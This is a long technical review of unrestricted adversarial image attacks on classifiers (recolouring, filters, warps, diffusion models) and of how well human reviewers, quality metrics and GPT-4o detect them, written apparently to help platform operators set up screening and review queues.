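Raising saturation is riskier for the attacker. Two neighbouring pixels on a grey wall might be (100, 100, 101) and (101, 100, 100), a difference nobody can see. The first is a very weak blue and the second a very weak red. If the attack adds 0.3 to the saturation of both, they become about (70, 70, 101) and (101, 70, 70), and the wall fills with coloured speckle that either a reviewer or a pixel test could catch.

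### Recolouring within plausible limits

A uniform colour shift affects skin, grass and curtains alike, although viewers have firm expectations about the colour of only some of them. *ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, uses a segmentation network to label the parts of a picture so that they can be recoloured differently. Lightness stays fixed everywhere, and people keep their original colours. Vegetation can shift only within the green-to-yellow quarter of the colour plane, and sky and water only within the green-to-blue quarter. Anything else can take any colour.

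These limits are rough. The rule for sky excludes red, so the attack would push a natural red sunset towards blue. The result also depends on accurate segmentation, because every pixel in a region receives the same colour shift. This preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the region, but if the network misplaces a border by a few pixels, a strip of wall may take on the colour of the curtain beside it.

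ColorFool does well against tests of how a classifier responds to mild changes in an image. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector much like feature squeezing, using reduced colour depth, median smoothing and JPEG compression. On photographs of private places, it flagged 99% of DeepFool images and 95% of BIM images but only 25% of ColorFool images. Even 25% may overstate how well the detector works, because the researchers set a separate threshold for every strength of every operation, each allowing 5% of clean images to be flagged. The combined false-positive rate could therefore be well above 5%.

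ColorFool also tests a version of its attack with no limits on colour. The paper describes the resulting colours as unrealistic, yet the detector caught only about 27% of the images. On ImageNet, NIMA gave images from both versions an average score of about 5.24, compared with 5.23 for the clean photographs. Removing the colour limits makes a difference to people, but it changed neither automatic measure much. An operator shouldn't take a good NIMA score as evidence that an image would fool a reviewer.

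Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, replaced hand-written limits with colours from real photographs. They collected 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region. For a new picture, the attack picks a distribution for each region, mixes them according to the regions' areas, and recolours the picture to match:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here x is a pixel's colour, μ is the picture's average colour and μ_H is the target average. T is a 3-by-3 matrix that changes how widely the colours spread and how they vary together. With a single channel, T is the ratio of the target standard deviation to the original one. If the channel averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and the target averages 25 with a standard deviation of 6, T is 6/4 = 1.5. A pixel at 14 moves to 1.5 × (14 − 10) + 25 = 31.

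The attack applies a single colour matrix, T, to the whole picture, so it matches an overall palette but can't guarantee that each region gets the colours chosen for it. The matrix also creates no new borders, and it changes local brightness patterns much as a smooth tint would.

Yuan and colleagues tested greyscale conversion as a defence against these images. VGG-19 mislabelled 57.7% of the adversarial images in colour and 37.9% in greyscale, but greyscale also raised its error rate on clean images from 11.4% to 26.7%. JPEG compression raised the error rate on adversarial images to 62.6%, which the researchers attribute to compression damaging features that the network needs. It also raised the error rate on clean images from 11.4% to 17.4%.

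Bhattad and colleagues used a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. Their attack keeps the picture's lightness and searches for hints that make the network produce misleading colours. Because the network has learned to keep colours smooth within objects, the changes are smooth too, but they still leave patches where the colour changes and the lightness doesn't. In most photographs the two change together at the edges of objects, so a test that compared colour edges with lightness edges might find these patches. The test would also have to avoid flagging painted walls, coloured lighting and ordinary retouching.

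The same researchers built a texture attack, which transfers surface detail from a picture in the wrong class. Its changes are structured and fine-grained, so they give tests for unusual fine detail more to detect than a tint does.

### Photo filters

People often apply filters to their photographs, so an adversarial image made with filters can pass for an ordinary edited one. In *One-for-Many*, Baia searches for sequences of Instagram-style filters that change saturation, contrast and brightness, sharpen edges or add a gradient of light. The search needs only the classifier's final answers. Sequences of three filters fooled VGG-19 on 79.0% of pictures, and sequences of six fooled it on 95.9%.

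The filtered images are as natural as their originals, or slightly more so, when measured by NIQE, where lower scores are better. Images with six filters averaged about 30.0, compared with about 32.5 for their originals. However, NIQE measures quality, and a detector trained on similar statistics might flag images that look unusually good as well as those that look unusually bad.

Filters change some statistics more than others. Gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment, replaces a pixel value v with 255 × (v/255)^γ. At γ = 0.5, dark neighbouring pixels of 10 and 12 become about 50.5 and 55.3, more than doubling the gap between them, while bright neighbours of 200 and 202 end up only 1.1 apart. A test of raw differences between neighbours could detect this change, but local normalisation removes most of it because the curve is nearly straight within a small block. Sharpening and strong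 vignettes (darkened corners) leave more obvious traces, and *ALA* (2022), which describes an attack that alters lightness, notes that vignettes are uncommon enough to arouse suspicion.

Since filtered photographs are normal, it may be better to compare an adversarial image with an ordinary filtered version than with the original. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), viewers made this comparison using the same picture. If they saw no difference, the attack had passed as a normal edit, even where the edit was obvious. In most screening, too, a visible filter doesn't help a reviewer tell whether an image was attacked.

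### Small geometric distortions

An attacker can also move an image's pixels without changing their colours. Shifting or rotating the image keeps its content and most of its statistics, but Hosseini and Poovendran point out that rotation leaves black borders and tilted objects. Cropping removes the borders, and many unmanipulated photographs are also slightly tilted.

A subtler attack, by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues, moves each pixel by its own small distance. These local warps are hard to see in leaves or fur but easier to see in window frames, printed text and faces. They also smooth the image. A pixel moved halfway towards its neighbour takes the average of the two values, so 123 and 115 become 119. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, this halves its variance, while moving a pixel the full distance doesn't change the variance. A warped picture may therefore have uneven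 grain, but so may any picture that a phone has straightened or corrected for lens distortion.

Images warped this way to fool one classifier fool others less often than recoloured images do. Bhattad and colleagues made both kinds of image to fool the network ResNet-50, then tried them on another network, VGG-19. The warped images fooled the second network 8.9% of the time, and the recoloured ones fooled it 31.0% of the time.

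### Images altered or created by generative models

A generative model learns to produce pictures like those it was trained on, so an attacker can search its outputs for one that the classifier gets wrong. Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. According to Bhattad and colleagues, these attacks worked on small or simple sets of images but seldom scaled up to ImageNet. The subject of a generated picture may also change. If a robin turns into a bird that people would call a sparrow, a classifier that labels it "sparrow" is right and the attack has failed.

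Diffusion models have since become the main tool for such attacks, according to *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026). In training, software mixes each photograph with more and more noise, and the model learns to undo this. After step t, the mixture is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. When α_t is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. Noise at that level hides fine texture but leaves the broad layout. To make a picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Many models do this on a latent, a compressed version of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

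Attackers intervene at different points in this process. In the basic method described in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker makes small changes to the partly noisy latents. Later steps work each change into the picture, where it may appear as a different arrangement of leaves or folds of cloth. This method is meant to stop AI models from working out where a photograph was taken, so someone who uploads an adversarial image may only want privacy.

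*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack as the first attack to use a diffusion model to alter an image's latents instead of its pixels. AdvDiff steers the image towards the wrong label while the model generates it. Diff-PGD is closer to an ordinary restricted attack, but it passes the image through a diffusion model while searching for adversarial changes, which tends to remove changes that look like noise.

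An attacker must alter an image enough to change the classifier's label while preserving the original picture. At each step of *ScoreAdv* (2025), the diffusion model first removes a little noise. The attack then follows the classifier's gradient to move the result towards the wrong label, and blends it with a copy of a reference image at the same noise level. Giving the reference more weight should keep the picture closer to it, but also weakens the attack. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats changing the label and preserving the picture as conflicting aims and handles them in separate stages.

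The usual argument for making adversarial images with diffusion models is that their outputs follow the distribution of natural images. *TRAIL* (2025) makes this argument but also notes that the result may differ visibly from the original, because the model rebuilds the picture over many steps. Its method also updates the diffusion model's weights during the attack to suit the attacker's aim. This weakens the argument, because the altered model has learned from something other than ordinary photographs.

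The generative model has learned only an approximation of its training images, which may differ from the images a platform receives. Its decoder also regenerates every pixel, so camera grain disappears or changes, and small lettering, distant faces and repeated patterns can come out slightly wrong, even in areas unrelated to the attack. Reviewers should check these details first. In a medical scan, the decoder might alter a small feature that matters for the diagnosis.

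A pixel test or a batch test might pick up the decoder's traces, though clean AI-generated pictures carry similar ones.

Recent attacks also need less access to the classifier. Earlier methods needed its gradients, but *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* steers generation with probabilities obtained by querying the classifier. Withholding the probabilities would block this attack but not AdvDiffEdit, another diffusion attack, because the only feedback it needs is whether the system accepts or rejects each picture. A platform reveals this whenever it publishes an upload or takes one down.

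### How the families compare

No family of attacks reliably achieves all three kinds of naturalness. The judgements below are based on measured results and inferences from the formulas. A crude example of any attack will be less natural than these judgements suggest.

| Family | Close to the original? | Plausible without it? | Statistically ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform hue and saturation shifts | Shapes yes, colours no | For cars and clothes, but seldom for skin or grass | Mostly, apart from speckle in grey areas |
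| Recolouring within plausible limits | Usually not | Often, if the limits and region borders are right | Mostly, though colour and lightness edges may not match |
| Photo filters | Usually not | Yes, at everyday strengths | By NIQE, yes; sharpening and added grain can stand out |
| Small geometric distortions | To the eye, often; pixel by pixel, no | Yes, unless borders show or straight lines bend | Mostly, with some smoothing |
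| Altered by a diffusion model | Varies, and may drift | Often, apart from lettering and other small details | Uncertain, because the decoder leaves its own traces |
| Created from nothing | There is no original | Depends on the model and the subject | Uncertain, for the same reason |

Only a screen with access to the original can use the first property. On the example platform, a large change is little disadvantage to the attacker if it looks plausible. Colour judgements also vary between viewers, which is partly why Fazlija and colleagues tested their raters for colour blindness.

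### Natural colour and success on unseen classifiers

In *GLoFool* (2024), Agarla and Cavallaro compared their colour attack with five earlier ones. GLoFool first applies a random series of photo filters to the whole picture, then shifts the colour of each region. It makes the shifts larger with each attempt and stops when the classifier gives a new label. One version aims for image quality, while the other allows larger changes and keeps the third successful image, which is meant to fool classifiers not used in the attack.

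The table shows results for images made to fool ResNet-18, ordered from smallest to largest colour difference. HaarPSI measures similarity to the original, mainly in edges and larger structures, and a score of 1 means the images are identical. The last three columns show success on classifiers that the attack never used. The ACE and ACF attacks tune colour filters using the classifier's gradients.

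| Attack | ΔE | HaarPSI | ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoFool, quality version | 22.4 | 0.56 | 93.6% | 31.9% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| GLoFool, transfer version | 25.1 | 0.52 | 99.6% | 36.3% | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| ColorFool | 27.3 | 0.59 | 93.0% | 16.1% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 34.8 | 0.44 | 92.7% | 44.1% | 32.7% | 18.3% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 35.2 | 0.64 | 92.3% | 24.7% | 22.3% | 11.1% |
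| ACE | 38.2 | 0.49 | 99.5% | 31.6% | 13.0% | 5.6% |
| ACF | 43.2 | 0.46 | 97.5% | 34.9% | 15.2% | 7.2% |

The quality version has the smallest colour difference, but at 22.4 it is still about ten times the smallest difference people can see side by side. This version fooled ResNet-18 93.6% of the time and ConvNeXt-L only 5.0%. Natural Color Fool fooled all three unseen classifiers most often, and its images were the least similar to the originals.

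The hue shift has the highest HaarPSI, which indicates that the image is similar to the original, but also a large ΔE, which indicates that its colours are different. This is because the shift changes colours a lot but leaves edges mostly in place. Reporting only one of these measures can make an attack look more faithful to the original than it is.

A large colour change doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on other models. ACF had the largest colour difference of all but fooled ConvNeXt-L only 7.2% of the time. The kind of change matters too, and Natural Color Fool probably benefits from drawing on a wide range of real palettes. When Yuan and colleagues removed its colour library, its success rate on an unseen VGG-19 fell from 57.7% to 18.6%.

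An attack that stops as soon as it fools one classifier usually changes the image less, but is also less likely to fool other classifiers. Suppose one classifier starts to mislabel a picture when a tint reaches strength 12, and another when it reaches 20. An attacker testing against the first can stop at 12, but the second will still label the picture correctly. To fool a classifier they can't test, attackers have to add more tint without knowing how much is enough, and the extra tint may make the change noticeable to a reviewer.

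Attackers tend to need larger changes to fool more accurate classifiers, even when they can test against them. ConvNeXt-L labels 96.4% of the clean pictures correctly, compared with 83.9% for ResNet-18. When Agarla and Cavallaro ran ColorFool directly against ConvNeXt-L, its average colour difference (ΔE) rose from 27.3 to 43.9 and its success rate fell from 93.0% to 50.7%. For the transfer version of GLoFool, ΔE rose from 25.1 to 34.3. ΔE did not rise for the three attacks that use gradients, and it fell for ACF. These attacks don't enlarge their changes step by step as the others do, so the increase may depend on how the attack searches.

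Limiting colour changes can make an attack less effective. ColorFool images made against ResNet-50 fooled AlexNet, a classifier not used to create them, on 59.2% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.9% for uniform hue shifts. Shamsabadi and colleagues explain that the hue shift also changes regions that matter most to the classifier, including those where people notice odd colours. When Bhattad and colleagues made their recolouring attack keep more of the original colours, the share of images that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression fell from 52.3% to 38.2%.

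*IDATA* (2026), which presents a newer diffusion attack, reports that removing pixel limits improves both transfer to unseen classifiers and imperceptibility. An unrestricted attack can do better on both because it replaces fine noise with changes that affect more classifiers and that people expect to see. This is consistent with the results for GLoFool, since an attacker without a pixel limit still has to decide how much to change the colours.

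An operator can influence how strongly attackers alter an image by limiting what they learn from the classifier. The transfer version of GLoFool needed an average of 131 attempts per success against ResNet-18 and 457 against ConvNeXt-L. Attackers who make those attempts on the platform risk setting off a test on the account's uploads. They can avoid that risk by practising on a different classifier, but then they have to choose between a subtle change that may not work and a stronger one that a reviewer is more likely to see.

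## What people notice when they inspect images

Whether a reviewer notices an alteration depends on the instructions, the time available and whether the original is there for comparison. In one experiment, people noticed 98.6% of images altered with an Instagram filter when each was shown beside its original, and at most 39% when the original wasn't shown.

### Ratings of six unrestricted attacks

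SCOOTER, the study that formally defined unrestricted attacks, also measured how such attacks look to people. Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a service for online studies. Each participant had to pass a colour-blindness test, then pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Of the first 128 recruits, only 74 passed both tests and finished the study.

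The 346 participants who finished each rated 106 images: 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images from a single attack and six attention checks. They rated each image on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Images appeared one at a time, so nobody saw an original beside its altered version. The software drew the images at random from a pool of 2,966 photographs, so on average a participant saw both versions of fewer than one picture.

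The instructions defined "modified" broadly to include filters, greyscale, odd colours, noise and unusually sharp edges. Participants also learned that the real photographs dated from the early 2000s and might look dull, or yellowish if taken indoors.

Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models. All six had to fool a ResNet-50 classifier that other researchers had hardened against restricted attacks, and any wrong label counted as a success. The table lists the attacks from the smallest gap in ratings to the largest.

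| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, adversarial images | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
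| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Natural Color Fool defeated the classifier on nearly every photograph, but people rated its images close to "definitely modified". AdvPP came nearest to fooling people, but it defeated the classifier on only about 240 of the 2,966 photographs. Even its gap of 1.11 is more than five times the 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues allow, so no attack passed.

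AdvPP and ACA also lowered people's ratings of the real photographs, to 0.59 and 0.72 from about 0.9 or 1.0 in the other experiments. Participants took about eight seconds per image instead of six. A convincing attack may therefore also harm a screen by making reviewers doubt clean images.

Fazlija and colleagues describe typical flaws of each attack. Natural Color Fool often spreads an unrealistic colour over the whole picture, while Bhattad and colleagues' method leaves patches of colour. DiffAttack can make textures too smooth and damage written text. AdvPP sharpens edges slightly and deforms the background, and ACA tends to make the main object look abstract. These are the researchers' own observations. Participants gave only ratings, so nobody knows which flaws they relied on.

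Each average covers all of an attack's images, but an attacker with 240 AdvPP images would submit the most convincing one. A mean of −0.52 doesn't rule out that some pass for real.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Researchers often compare two averages by testing whether the true difference could be zero. Suppose a small study finds that real photographs score 0.5 points higher than adversarial images, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.3 to 1.3, includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes a difference of a full point, which would be easy to notice. If a non-significant result counted as proof that an attack was imperceptible, researchers could make almost any attack pass by recruiting too few people.

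Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which assumes that the two averages differ by more than 0.2 points unless the data show otherwise. An attack passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above would fail. A large study with a difference of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.02 would pass, because its interval runs from 0.07 to 0.13, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

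The researchers derived the 0.2 margin from the ratings. For each colour attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and checked how far the average rating for real photographs moved. In the widest case, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92. A difference below 0.2 could therefore come from which participants took part. The margin is a sensible limit for comparing attacks, but it doesn't show that reviewers would treat two sets of images alike if their ratings differed by 0.2. The gaps were 1.11 or more, so the exact margin didn't affect the result.

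### Automatic quality scores ranked the attacks backwards

Many papers on unrestricted attacks support their claims of naturalness with automatic scores alone. Fazlija and colleagues computed seven scores that compare an attack's images with the real photographs using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. For each score, they gave the best attack six points and the worst attack one point. Natural Color Fool came first with 29 points, followed by Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring (18), DiffAttack (17), the hue shift (16), AdvPP (14) and ACA (11). This is the reverse of the order in the table, except that AdvPP and ACA have swapped places.

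The number of images in each set probably explains part of this. The scores used every successful image, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 240 for AdvPP. A larger set covers more of the variety in the real photographs, which improves several of the scores. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of realism, also tends to come out worse for small sets. The kernel distance is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy and should depend less on the number of images. The hue shift ranked first on this measure and AdvPP second, which is much closer to people's judgments. But Natural Color Fool also ranked well ahead of ACA, and people disagreed. An operator can't use any of these scores to predict what reviewers will notice.

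### A vision-language model as a pre-screener

A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text, so an operator can ask it the same question they would ask a human reviewer. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a condensed version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate each image from −2 to +2. The table shows how often its rating fell on the correct side of zero.

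| Images | Rated correctly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 95.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% |
| Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring | 90.2% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% |
| ACA | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 29.5% |

GPT-4o did worst on the AdvPP images, which people also found hardest. It rated them as far more trustworthy than people did, with an average of 0.50 compared with −0.52. It would therefore help reviewers least on the images where they most need help. It could still be useful before the review stage, to check the many images that no reviewer sees.

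At the June 2025 price of about $0.0017 per image, rating the example platform's million daily uploads with GPT-4o would cost roughly $1,700 a day. Reviewing the false alarms would cost more, because if the platform sent reviewers every image that GPT-4o did not rate as real, the 4.2% error rate would add about 42,000 clean images to the daily queue.

The real number would probably be higher, because the researchers removed photographs with visible filters, borders or watermarks from the test set, and many uploads have them. They also prompted GPT-4o to treat filtered and greyscale pictures as modified. An operator could tell the model to ignore ordinary edits, but it might then flag fewer of the colour attacks, which it detected best.

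These rates apply to one model and one prompt, so an operator considering a newer model should measure them again. SCOOTER's images are public, and rating all 9,890 would have cost about $16 at GPT-4o's price. A newer model might have been trained on some of them, so a few hundred new images would make the test more reliable. The test would also need attacks aimed at the model itself. SCOOTER's attacks targeted only ResNet-50, so its results are weak evidence about an attacker who knows that a vision-language model will inspect the picture.

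### What the original adds

SCOOTER's participants did not see the original images. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much seeing the original helps. They used 20 published attacks to make images from six collections, and collected more than 30,000 judgements from computer-science students. Ten of the attacks alter an image to fool a classifier that has already been trained. The other ten are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier beforehand so that it responds to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch. The study's overall averages therefore combine results for backdoor images and ordinary adversarial images.

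Participants worked in one of three conditions. In the first, they judged whether an image looked identical to its original. In the other two, they judged whether a single image looked suspicious, either on its own or with three clean pictures from the same collection for reference.

| What participants could compare with | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
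| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Without a reference, participants were more suspicious and less accurate than when they saw three clean images. Liu and colleagues point out that they caught more attacks, and reject the common claim that attacks are likely to escape people who don't know the collection. But detection rose by less than 6 points, while false alarms rose by 11. People who guess at random flag attacked and clean images equally often, so a smaller gap between the two rates means people are worse at telling the images apart. A platform could cheaply give its reviewers a similar reference by showing them a few verified clean uploads of the same kind.

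Having the original image helps people detect some attacks more than others. Participants flagged 62.0% of images with adversarial noise when they had the original and 49.4% when they had only reference images. Most of these attacks used a limit of 8/255. Participants detected visible patches around 90% of the time in every condition. They detected changes to the whole picture, such as filters and colour shifts, 72.9% of the time with the original and about half the time without it. Detection of the Instagram filter fell the most, from 98.6% to between 33% and 39%. Since participants with no reference also flagged 23.7% of clean images, many of the filtered images must have looked no more suspicious than ordinary ones.

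Even when shown the original alongside the altered image, participants noticed two of the attacks less than 30% of the time each. These were C&W and a backdoor attack that smoothly warps the image. Pixel tests are also poor at detecting C&W noise, so a screen would need a test of the classifier's response, such as feature squeezing.

Noise is easier to see against a blue sky or a white wall than in a busy scene. Some clean pictures also look more suspicious than others. Without reference images, participants flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs but 48.8% of clean images from MNIST-M, a collection of digits pasted onto coloured textures. With three reference images, they flagged 30.3% of the clean MNIST-M images. Reviewers may also wrongly flag memes and collages, since these too combine elements that don't belong together.

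Liu and colleagues also compared people's judgements with 24 numerical measures of similarity or quality. When participants had the original, 11 of the measures ranked the attacks much as people did, with correlations above 0.7. Without the original, none reached that level. The measures matched people's judgements better within a single kind of attack. For noise alone, LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a neural network, had a correlation of 0.81 when participants had reference images and 0.75 when they had none. A researcher can therefore use LPIPS to judge which of two noise attacks is more visible, but not to reliably predict whether people would find noise or a filter more suspicious.

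### How strong the noise must be

A limit of 8/255 is common in research, but an attacker can often use much less. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to identify perturbed photographs of birds at limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

Participants first saw one example of strong noise and one of weak noise, each paired with a clean image. They then judged 50 images one at a time. These were five versions of each of ten photographs, including the clean version. Participants could not compare the versions side by side, but they could remember how a bird had looked a few images earlier.

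Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed the weakest noise, but they identified most images perturbed at 4/255 or above, and more than 80% at 8/255. This is well above the 49.4% that Liu and colleagues found for noise with reference images. But Redgrave and Czajka's participants had seen what strong noise looks like, and 40 of their 50 images were perturbed, so "perturbed" was a good guess when they were unsure. Both conditions would tend to raise the detection rate and are not typical of a review queue.

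In the same paper, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 73.7% of clean bird photographs but only 0.15% of those attacked at 1/255. An attacker facing that classifier therefore has no reason to use noise that people can see. The batch tests in USAD also lost much of their power at 1/255, so a screen can't rely on either the tests or the human reviewers to catch such weak noise.

Hardening a classifier makes human reviewers more useful because attackers must make larger, more noticeable changes to fool it. One hardened ResNet-50 labelled 53.2% of clean photographs correctly, but only 44.0% with perturbations of 1/255, 20.9% at 4/255 and 5.6% at 8/255. An attacker needed about 4/255 to overturn most of its correct answers, and at that size people begin to notice the changes more often than not. Hardening also lowered this classifier's accuracy on clean photographs by 20 percentage points,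 which few operators would accept.

### Attacks on objects in front of the camera

Some attackers paint or cover a real object so that a camera's software misreads it. Pixel tests miss these attacks, but a person may notice them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 papers on them in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*. Twenty described the attack as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support the claim and only five had asked people. Such claims have become more common, and half of the 26 papers from 2020 onwards made one, according to Li and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials*.

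Li and colleagues tested the claims with 2,688 pictures of cars produced in a driving simulator. Some cars were plain, some had harmless painted designs and the rest carried patterns from one of five attacks. The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. They did not see an unaltered version for comparison. Plain cars averaged 3.93, while MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, averaged 2.77.

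Attacks looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions alone could raise an attack's naturalness rating by up to 34.73%. The ranking of attacks could also change. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at ten metres and from some angles. A rating from one viewpoint is therefore a poor guide to the rating from another. A reviewer with several frames from a traffic camera should look at the ones taken at the closest range, where attacks tend to look less natural.

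Eye tracking showed that participants gave lower ratings when they looked mainly at the vehicle. Close attention may expose the pattern, or a strange pattern may draw the eye, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

A low naturalness rating is also weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems, because participants judged whether a car looked natural, not whether somebody had tried to fool a camera. Many owners put cartoons or advertisements on their cars, so a reviewer who rejected every odd-looking vehicle would reject those cars too.

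### Whether adversarial images sway people's own labels

A reviewer might miss the alteration but still label the image correctly, as when a moderator recognizes a prohibited picture. Human review would be a weaker safeguard if adversarial images could also change what people think they see.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial perturbations can mislead people under severe time pressure. Each of 38 participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", for images that appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The researchers built the perturbations to fool ten neural networks at once, after adding a layer to each that imitates the blur at the edge of human vision. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the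 usual limit in research, and the noise was plainly visible.

Noise can lower accuracy simply by making an image harder to see, so the experiment included two controls. In one, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but misaligned it with the picture. In the other, neither available answer was correct, which let the researchers check whether the perturbation pushed people towards a particular label. For instance, a participant might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". Elsayed and colleagues concluded that adversarial images influenced people's choices.

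The result probably has little bearing on a reviewer who looks at an image for six seconds, almost 100 times the 63 milliseconds in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues. They chose a perturbation strength at which people with unlimited time would still see the original object. A reviewer skimming a page of thumbnails is closer to the experiment's conditions, but still spends much longer on each image.

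Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people more time and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them instead to guess which label a machine had given an image. The first experiment used meaningless-looking patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel. Participants chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

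One experiment instead asked participants to label the same patterns themselves, answering "What is this?" from a list of 48 labels. Ninety percent of them chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict, and participants as a group did so for 81% of the images. Chance is about 2% with 48 labels, so a person could beat it and still disagree with the machine most of the time. The patterns also had no correct label that participants could have chosen instead. Someone may choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob without believing it is a bagel.

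Pictures with a clear subject are a harder test. Zhou and Firestone showed people altered handwritten digits and asked how the machine had labeled each one, leaving the true digit out of the options. Again, most did better than chance. They could see some resemblance to the wrong digit, but the experiment doesn't suggest that they would have chosen it over the right one. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could guess the machine's label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel.

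These findings are mostly reassuring for moderation, because a person who looks for a few seconds can still recognise a nude that a classifier has labelled "allowed". The experiments also suggest that showing reviewers the classifier's label could help them. In one experiment, the attack confined its noise to a corner of a photograph, and people could often tell which of two labels the noise had produced. Reviewers who see both a strange patch and an unexpected label might recognise an attack sooner, but they might also defer to the label.

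These results are less reassuring for medical scans, where the correct label may depend on a faint shadow that a perturbation could imitate or hide. Participants in these studies judged animals, vegetables, digits and household objects, which people recognise easily, and none had to make a difficult diagnosis.

### From study participants to working reviewers

Participants in these studies were probably better at noticing alterations than reviewers would be, partly because the researchers told them to look for changes. A moderator usually asks whether a picture breaks a rule, but an operator can narrow this difference by telling reviewers why the detector flagged an image. In SCOOTER, half the rated images were adversarial, so participants also had constant practice and good reason to expect more. Adversarial images may be far rarer in a real queue.

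SCOOTER's hardened classifier may also have made the attacks easier to spot than they would be elsewhere. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colour changes were more conspicuous than in the sample images the attacks' inventors had published. They suggest that either the inventors picked flattering samples or the hardened ResNet-50 required stronger changes. The second explanation would matter to most operators, because a platform with an unhardened classifier may face subtler versions of the same attacks, and its reviewers may rate them well above −1.69.

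Other differences favour the reviewer. SCOOTER's participants were untrained and spent six to eight seconds on an image, while a reviewer can enlarge a suspicious area and learn from past cases. Practice seems to help. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to match labels to images resembling television static, accuracy rose over only eight trials, although the task was short and different from a reviewer's.

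The hardest difference to correct for is that the researchers chose SCOOTER's clean photographs because they showed no sign of editing. Any image that looked edited was therefore adversarial, and participants could score well without telling a malicious edit from an innocent one. On a platform where people routinely filter, crop and recolour their pictures, a reviewer who applied SCOOTER's instructions would reject most Natural Color Fool images along with a large share of ordinary uploads. Reviewers who learned to ignore ordinary edits would accept those uploads, but they would also start to accept attacks that resemble such edits.

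## Setting the threshold and running the review queue

Even an accurate detector on a large platform flags far more clean images than adversarial ones, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on clean images. The operator has to choose a threshold that produces a manageable queue, then help reviewers find the few attacks in it. All rates and prices in the example below are assumptions.

### How many flagged images are attacks

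The example platform receives 1,000,000 images a day, 100 of them adversarial. Suppose the detector flags 1% of clean images and 90% of adversarial ones, and a reviewer spends six seconds on each, about as long as SCOOTER's participants did. Then:

- clean images flagged: 1% × 999,900 = 9,999
- adversarial images flagged: 90% × 100 = 90
- precision: 90 / 10,089 = 0.9%
- review time: 10,089 × 6 seconds, or about 17 hours

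The table compares this lenient threshold with a strict one and shows what happens at the lenient threshold if attackers make their images look more natural.

| | Lenient | Strict | Lenient, natural-looking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Images flagged | 10,089 | 1,060 | 10,029 |
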